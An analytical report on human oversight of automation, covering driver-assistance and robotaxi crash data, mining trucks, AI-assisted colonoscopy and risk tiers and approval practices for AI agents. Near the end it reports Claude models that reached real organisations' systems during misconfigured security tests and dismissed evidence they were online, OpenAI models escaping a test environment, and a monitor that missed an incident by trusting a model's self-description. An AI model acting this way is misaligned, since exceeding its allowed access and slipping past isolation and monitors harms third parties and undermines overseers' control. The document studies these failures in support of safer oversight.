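Accident cases are poor evidence of how often people intervene successfully, because investigators mostly see the failures. Suppose a test car's software fails to respond to 100 pedestrians and operators brake in time for 99 of them. An accident investigator would see only the remaining case, and the operators' success rate would appear to be zero. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but the Board's report doesn't include the number of times an operator had to brake for them.

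The first Lion Air crew's intervention is a rare documented success. It became widely known because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, the first flight might have been recorded only in a maintenance log, and engineers would have had one less reason to question MCAS. One success in three flights doesn't mean r was a third, since the crews faced different sensor errors and two of them flew the same faulty aircraft.

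Rules that require companies to report harmless events can reduce this bias. US nuclear plants have to report every actuation of the reactor protection system, which is why a detailed account of Arkansas exists although nobody was hurt. But this rule only covers events in which the protection system actuated. If the control room operator had noticed that the rod control was still automatic and switched it to manual, the reactor would have kept running and the rule would not have required a report.

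## Operating records from cars, mines and hospitals

To measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, researchers need records of crashes per mile driven or per insured car. Such records now exist for cars that a driver must supervise and for driverless taxis. They allow a rough test of the common suspicion that a capable machine with a human supervisor does worse than either a person working alone or a machine designed to operate without supervision.

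### Driver assistance that needs constant supervision

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), both funded by US insurers, have studied how level 2 systems, which a driver must constantly supervise, affect crashes. According to IIHS (2024), both studied the same Nissan and BMW models, some with level 2 systems and others with simpler features or none.

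The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) used insurance claims to compare driver assistance systems in Nissans and BMWs. Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and Nissan's level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking also had fewer of these claims, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, was associated with a larger drop. BMW's level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

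Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, keeping only the types that level 2 might prevent. At first sight, the Rogue's front-to-rear crashes favour more automation:

| Equipment | Crash rate compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
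| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. Below 37 mph it centres the car in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow. Cars with ProPILOT were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. Cicchino concluded that no clear evidence shows partial automation prevents crashes.

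These studies can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, because neither set of data shows whether the system was on when a car crashed. If drivers use level 2 for 10% of their miles and it cuts crashes on those miles by 30%, total crashes fall by only 3%, assuming those miles are otherwise as risky as the rest. Researchers could easily miss a drop that small, and could just as easily miss the effect of a 30% increase on those miles. The cars were also five to 11 years old by 2024, and newer systems may do better.

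The evidence is stronger for features that step in only when danger arises. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that HLDI's 2026 study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 found the benefits grew as manufacturers bundled and updated these features. The largest reduction in claims was 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Automatic emergency braking adds a machine-centred control to a car that a person still drives, so the driver still has reason to pay attention.

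### Whether stronger alerts keep drivers ready

Since level 2 depends on the driver's supervision, IIHS began rating how well cars enforce it. Engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down or hold a phone-sized foam block. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None passed every driver-monitoring test, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera. In January 2026 IIHS still listed the same 14 systems, none rated good. The cars date from 2021 to 2024, so the ratings are an unreliable guide to the newest models.

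IIHS wants two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver losing focus, and an automatic slowdown within 35 seconds. At 70 mph a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in 35. A system that meets these requirements can limit how long a driver is inattentive, but its alerts may come too late for a hazard that appears in the first few seconds.

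In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added controls and stronger alerts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, was on. Tesla conceded in its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

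Completing a recall doesn't prove that the remedy works. When NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, it opened a review of the update. Updated cars had already been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it.

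The 20 crashes justify an investigation, but to calculate a failure rate NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. The camera test is more damaging because it concerns the alerts themselves, and an alert that begins no sooner than before gives an inattentive driver no extra time. In late 2026 it was unclear whether the review had reached a conclusion.

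NHTSA has also been investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a driver to supervise it. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.9 million vehicles after more than 50 reports of traffic-safety violations. In March 2026 it moved a separate inquiry, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that usually comes before a possible recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

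The remedy for the feature in that article's title, which lets owners move a nearby car by phone, focused more on the machine. Tesla improved how the software detects obstacles and blocked cameras, and NHTSA ended the inquiry. The result is encouraging, although moving slowly around a car park is much easier than driving on a motorway.

Tesla has claimed "85% less crashes". A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office traces that figure to a revised Tesla methodology. Any such figure for a supervised car measures the driver and the software together. It needs to be compared with results for similar drivers in similar cars on similar roads, or the effect of good headlights could again be mistaken for an effect of the software.

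### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's driverless taxis operate at level 4, so nobody on board has to take over. The company's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

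Waymo built the comparison in four steps:

- It counted its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, including any injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.
- It calculated a human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, using passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
- It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
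- It raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police.

Without the last adjustment, which a sceptic would probably question, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human rate includes people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars with few safety features. The comparison can therefore be used to judge whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat.

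Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own result.

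IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts for where in the city its cars drive. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other operators don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

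The favourable comparison applies only to city streets. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company said no collisions or injuries resulted, and its city service continued. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

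Fixes to the machine need checking too. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because its cars were breaking the rules for passing school buses. According to CBT News, NHTSA was reviewing that fix in 2,895 vehicles a year later, and most of the incidents had happened after the change. A company's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a serious fault like this. Passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk but usually injures nobody, so the fault hardly affects the injury rate.

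### What remote staff contribute

Waymo's remote staff, like those at Cruise, advise a driverless taxi when it sends a request for help, but the car still drives itself, so they can help only with decisions that can wait.

Waymo's crash rates therefore reflect the combination of its software and the remote human help available to it. Another company with similar software but no remote help could not expect the same record.

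The freeway incidents show a weakness in this kind of help. A remote employee could probably recognise a closed construction zone in a few seconds, but a car that classifies the zone as open road has no trigger to request help. This protection therefore depends on the car detecting its own error, just as EASA's level 3A depends on an alert.

Tesla went further in removing the driver's role on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's safety certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It will take a while to learn how safe the service is. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence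 that it does better.

### Mines that keep people away from the trucks

Open-pit mines have run driverless haul trucks for more than a decade. ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining machines, provides for the trucks to work in an autonomous operating zone with controlled access. Unlike a city, a mine can put barriers around this zone and keep most people out.

In the formula for remaining harm, this measure reduces N, the number of encounters. Suppose a mine has 100,000 encounters a year between trucks and people, and the zone cuts them to 1,000. If nothing else changes, including the truck's software and people's alertness, injuries fall by 99%. The 99,000 avoided encounters also don't require a supervisor to react quickly.

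In 2014 an autonomous truck in Western Australia collided with a water cart and could have killed its driver. In 2019 an autonomous truck reversed into another at the Christmas Creek iron ore mine, also in Western Australia, but nobody was in either vehicle, so the collision could only damage equipment.

Water carts, graders and repair crews still have to enter the zone, so they will sometimes encounter the trucks. If drivers must radio for permission to enter, the control is human-centred and can fail when someone forgets. A gate that automatically stops the trucks whenever it opens would avoid that weakness. A mine could also fit every vehicle with a transmitter that the trucks detect, but a visitor's vehicle without one would then be a new hazard.

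Individual accidents don't give an accident rate. To compare mines, a regulator would also need to know how many hours the trucks operated and how many hours people spent inside the zone. Even an excellent injury record would be weak evidence that the trucks detect people reliably, because the trucks would rarely have encountered anyone. A manufacturer could not use that record to justify running the same software on a public road.

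### Doctors who work without the AI they are used to

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. This is a common form of supervised automation in hospitals, and it raises Bainbridge's question of whether people keep a skill when a machine does part of the work.

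*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

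The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Other changes could have caused some or all of the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

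Two other results are reasons for caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in the mix of patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in the unaided procedures.

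A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
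|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.69. The two trials measured slightly different things, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors.

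A three-year study at a single centre also found no decline in unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, though the study team included developers of the AI. The Polish result is therefore a warning that needs replication rather than an established effect of AI. The Norwegian and Polish results may differ because the Norwegian doctors knew the AI had gone for good, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomised crossover trial, which could test this.

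Even before that trial, a hospital can schedule some sessions without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, as the Polish centres could. It will then know how well its doctors can work if the AI fails.

### Whether the middle levels do worse

Researchers could not find a convincing safety benefit from level 2 beyond that of emergency braking, though the car records don't show that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Waymo's level 4 taxis have a large safety advantage over human drivers. These findings may not be enough to conclude that safety stops improving at the middle levels of autonomy and improves again once there is no driver.

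The studies' different baselines undermine that conclusion. IIHS compared Nissan's level 2 system with similar cars that already had emergency braking. Waymo and IIHS compared the taxis with all human drivers in the area, many of whose cars lacked that feature. Cicchino found that ProPILOT cars had a 62% lower front-to-rear crash rate than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was 48%. These two figures aren't comparable either, but they show how easily a different baseline could reverse the ranking.

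Roads and users differ as well. Private owners mostly use level 2 systems on motorways, where Waymo's benchmark has no data, and they decide when to switch them on. Waymo chooses its cities and maintains its own fleet. Reporting rules also differ, since a taxi company must report minor crashes that a private driver would never mention to the police or an insurer.

Better crash reports would still not show why level 4 cars have a lower crash rate than level 2 cars. A company removes the driver only when it believes the machine can manage alone, so level 4 cars tend to have more capable software and better sensors. The difference could come from the better machine, from the absence of a supervisor whom designers might wrongly rely on, or from both. Comparing the two levels therefore changes both p and r in the formula.

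The fairest test would run the same software on the same streets, with a supervisor in some cars and not in others. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened while someone was supervising the automation. To turn those 25 into a crash rate, researchers would need the number of supervised miles. They would also need to know where Waymo drove those miles, because a sensible operator puts its supervisors in the cars that are testing new software or driving in a new city.

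## AI software agents: risk tiers and records of human oversight

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can search the web, edit files, run code or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. People routinely run the same agent both with and without supervision, which researchers who study cars rarely see with driving software. One person may approve every action, while another lets the agent work unattended.

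Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The agent might treat two customers with similar names as one and delete a record the company needs. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends partly on what the company has left to the user.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels according to the user's role. The table applies these levels to the database.

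| Level | User's role | Database example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and asks the agent to compare particular entries |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, such as whether two branches of a firm count as duplicates. The user can pause it but may be unable to take over |
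| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer can keep a very capable agent at a low level by making it ask for approval before every step. An agent that can only use a calculator is at a high level if it works all day without supervision.

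Some other scales combine the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes one that runs from a single automated task at level 1 to all tasks without oversight at level 5. An agent that only resets passwords, but runs all night with nobody watching, would be at level 1 on that scale and at or near level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Their scale is more useful for deciding whether a person can intervene.

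At level 4, safety depends on the agent contacting the user at the right moment. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. EASA's level 3A and Waymo's remote assistance have the same weakness. Users can reduce this risk by listing in advance the actions that always need approval, such as deletions, if the software enforces the list. But if users approve requests without reading them, level 4 is little safer than level 5.

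Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. In their test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and then a user gives it increasing help until it succeeds often enough. Agents that need less help get a higher level. This test measures capability as well as design. A clumsy agent that deletes records without asking would need a lot of help to succeed, so it would get a low level even though its user has little chance to stop it. Developers would also have to submit evidence of how the agent interacts with its users, which is closer to the evidence required for a safety case.

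### From autonomy to a risk tier

Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a company combines the agent's level with twelve ratings, each from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). The results put the agent in one of three tiers:

- Tier 3 applies if any rating is 3 or the agent is at level 5.
- Tier 2 applies if the highest rating is 2.
- Tier 1 applies only if every rating is 1.

Tier 1 controls include documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 controls include a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can call for outside validation, reports to regulators and board approval.

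One of the framework's examples is an agent that uses outside services while a person watches and can step in. It is at level 3 and has these ratings:

| Dimension | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | The agent acts, but a person can intervene |
| Decision scope | 2 | Its decisions affect a whole business function |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | One error can cause others later in a chain of actions |
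| Action authority | 2 | It can create or change content |
| System reach | 3 | It can use other organisations' systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | A failure could affect a team or department |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers information within a session |
| Reversibility | 2 | People can undo some of its actions |
| Control authority | 1 | It does not supervise other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | It handles internal or confidential data |
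| Aggregation risk | 2 | It combines some data from different places |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Data can leave by several tools or external routes |

The agent is in tier 3 because it has two ratings of 3, regardless of its total of 25 or its average of 2.08. If the company requires a person to approve every action, the autonomy rating drops to 1, but the agent stays in tier 3. If the company instead confines the agent to internal systems and a few controlled outputs, both 3s become 2s and the agent moves to tier 2.

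The average has no effect on the tier. If every rating is 1, the average is 1, and in all other cases the highest rating determines the tier. Using the highest rating is sound because a long list of harmless features shouldn't cancel out a dangerous one, but it makes the tiers rather coarse. Four of the framework's seven example agents are in tier 3 and none is in tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is in tier 2.

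The ratings also depend on judgement, as stated in the framework. Under its rubric, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 for action authority. But in the framework's example, agents that make purchases and payments score 1, which puts them in tier 2. A second assessor could reasonably choose 3, which would put the same agents in tier 3.

### From risk to a form of oversight

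The method in *AI and Human Oversight* runs in the opposite direction. An organisation first rates how strongly the AI's output influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A matrix combines the two into a level of risk, which then determines what people do. The proposal has three worked examples:

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | High | High | High | Command: a loan officer makes the final decision and can suspend the AI |
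| Predicting which students may struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | Approval: a teacher or counsellor reviews each prediction before acting on it |
| Scheduling patients | Medium | Low | Low-medium | Monitoring: staff step in if something looks wrong |

TrustX treats autonomy as a source of risk, which suits a company assessing a finished product. Here, the organisation sets the autonomy after it knows the risk, which suits a company still designing its product.

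The second approach can become circular. Once a loan officer studies each application and makes the decision, the AI's influence may fall from high to low. The same matrix then gives a medium risk, which requires only approval. If the bank then relaxes its oversight, the AI's influence rises again. The bank can avoid this by rating influence as if nobody were checking, much as engineers who use MIL-STD-882E grade severity before counting any safeguards.

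Neither method includes intervention time as a separate factor. A loan application can usually wait a day for an officer, but an agent can delete thousands of database records in a few minutes. *AI and Human Oversight* does count the chance of detecting an error before it causes harm, and warns that human review can cause delays in an emergency.

### Singapore's guidance and one company's tiers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use agents. It separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do. It treats autonomy mainly as something that makes errors more likely, while access to sensitive data and irreversible actions make errors worse.

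IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent continuously, so it recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's programming agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. If a command looks suspicious, the agent may have to ask again even if the user has allowed similar commands before.

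Another case study comes from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then set three limits:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets and access requests | Act once the person who asked confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
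| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes and software releases | Nothing, because people do this work |

The question about realistic review is valuable because Dayos has to consider whether a reviewer could do the job before counting on the review. The first tier still deserves some caution. If an audit finds days later that the agent granted access by mistake, an engineer can withdraw the access but can't undo what someone read in the meantime.

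IMDA also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections or very quick responses may mean reviewers have stopped checking. These records would give organisations some evidence of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act only requires overseers to be aware of.

The rejection rate can be misleading by itself. If an agent makes one mistake in every 100 requests, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of them. A reviewer who rejects 1% at random has the same rejection rate but catches only one mistake in 100. An organisation could tell the two apart by adding requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer rejects. This test is worthwhile because reviewers can accept wrong suggestions, as radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment.

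### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures from ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, studied its programming agent, Claude Code, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users can also interrupt it during a turn, which is the period from when it starts working until it stops. Experienced users did both more often:

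| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code approved every action automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in effect a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. That is plausible, but experience may not be the cause. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, or given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction.

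An interruption doesn't always prevent a failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share also applies to experienced users, they gave context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking is useful if it happens at the right moments, but Anthropic did not establish that it did.

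The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch easily. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for vigilance.

Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less involved where errors may be harder to spot. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

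Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it. Lawyers and doctors may not be able to check an agent's work as quickly.

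The most important figure missing for a safety case is r, the share of errors that users correct in time. Anthropic counted interruptions, but not the errors that users let through. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious error or hardly any.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion has some support elsewhere. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Users who approve so many requests have little reason to read the next one carefully, even if most of their decisions are right.

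### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The database agent would be safer without permission to delete anything. It could list the suspected duplicates, and a person could delete them in a separate program. IMDA recommends software-enforced limits over written instructions to the agent. If the agent misreads or ignores an instruction not to delete records, the database can still reject the command.

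If the agent needs to delete records, the company can make deletion reversible, for example by having the database hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. The agent would work just as quickly, but people would have a month to correct a mistake instead of almost no time. This would help with many errors that people notice only when a customer complains, but not with a confidential file that the agent has already sent to someone else.

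Software can also take over the approval step. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier sorts actions into safe and dangerous and blocks the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases. If it stopped the other 89% of an agent's harmful actions in ordinary use, it would reduce harm as much as cutting the agent's error rate to a ninth. That would be a large gain, but hardly enough for an agent that could wipe a hospital's records.

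Isolation limits the damage from whatever the other controls miss. A developer runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment with little or no connection to other systems, so that its mistakes stay inside. Like the mine's fenced zone, the sandbox works only if it is kept closed.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had given the models security exercises that involved breaking into simulated computers and told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

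The same outside partner had built all four exercises, which is the kind of common-cause risk that the nuclear regulators warned about. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. That left isolation as the main barrier, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

An intervention time of many hours gives no protection if nobody looks until months later. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person took part while the models were working. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 records. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August.

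The models were also an unreliable safeguard. One stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These findings are a serious problem for any safety case that relies on an agent to recognise when it should stop and ask.

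Anthropic then tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the behaviour. Its new live monitors caught it reliably. Another kind of monitor, which reviewed the records afterwards, missed one incident because it relied on the model's own description of its surroundings. This kind of monitor needs independent evidence, such as a record of network connections.

Models can also break out of isolation. Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had done so in a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A simple connection test before each run could detect a link that someone had left open, but not a weakness that a model might find hours later. A safety case that relies on isolation therefore needs checks throughout the run, not only before it.

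### What a 35-second halt can prevent

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the database agent deletes ten records a second, it could delete another 350 in that time.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a system gives the order. TechSpot reported that in August OpenAI set itself a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff could not rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the work. An agent could therefore run for an hour before the order came, long enough to make 36,000 deletions at ten a second.

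These are outer limits, and OpenAI may usually respond much faster, but they show that a faster alert would help most. In this example, halving the time allowed for the alert would save 9,000 records, while halving the halt time would save 175.

An automatic halt can avoid the wait for a person to step in. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access, and the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This rule is easy to automate because these models should have no outside connection during training.

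Such a rule is harder to write for the database, because a wrong deletion looks much like a right one. The company could still make the agent stop after 100 deletions until a person has checked them. At ten deletions a second, the agent would reach that limit in ten seconds, well before a 35-second halt could take effect. The reviewer could then take an hour to look through the list while the agent waits.
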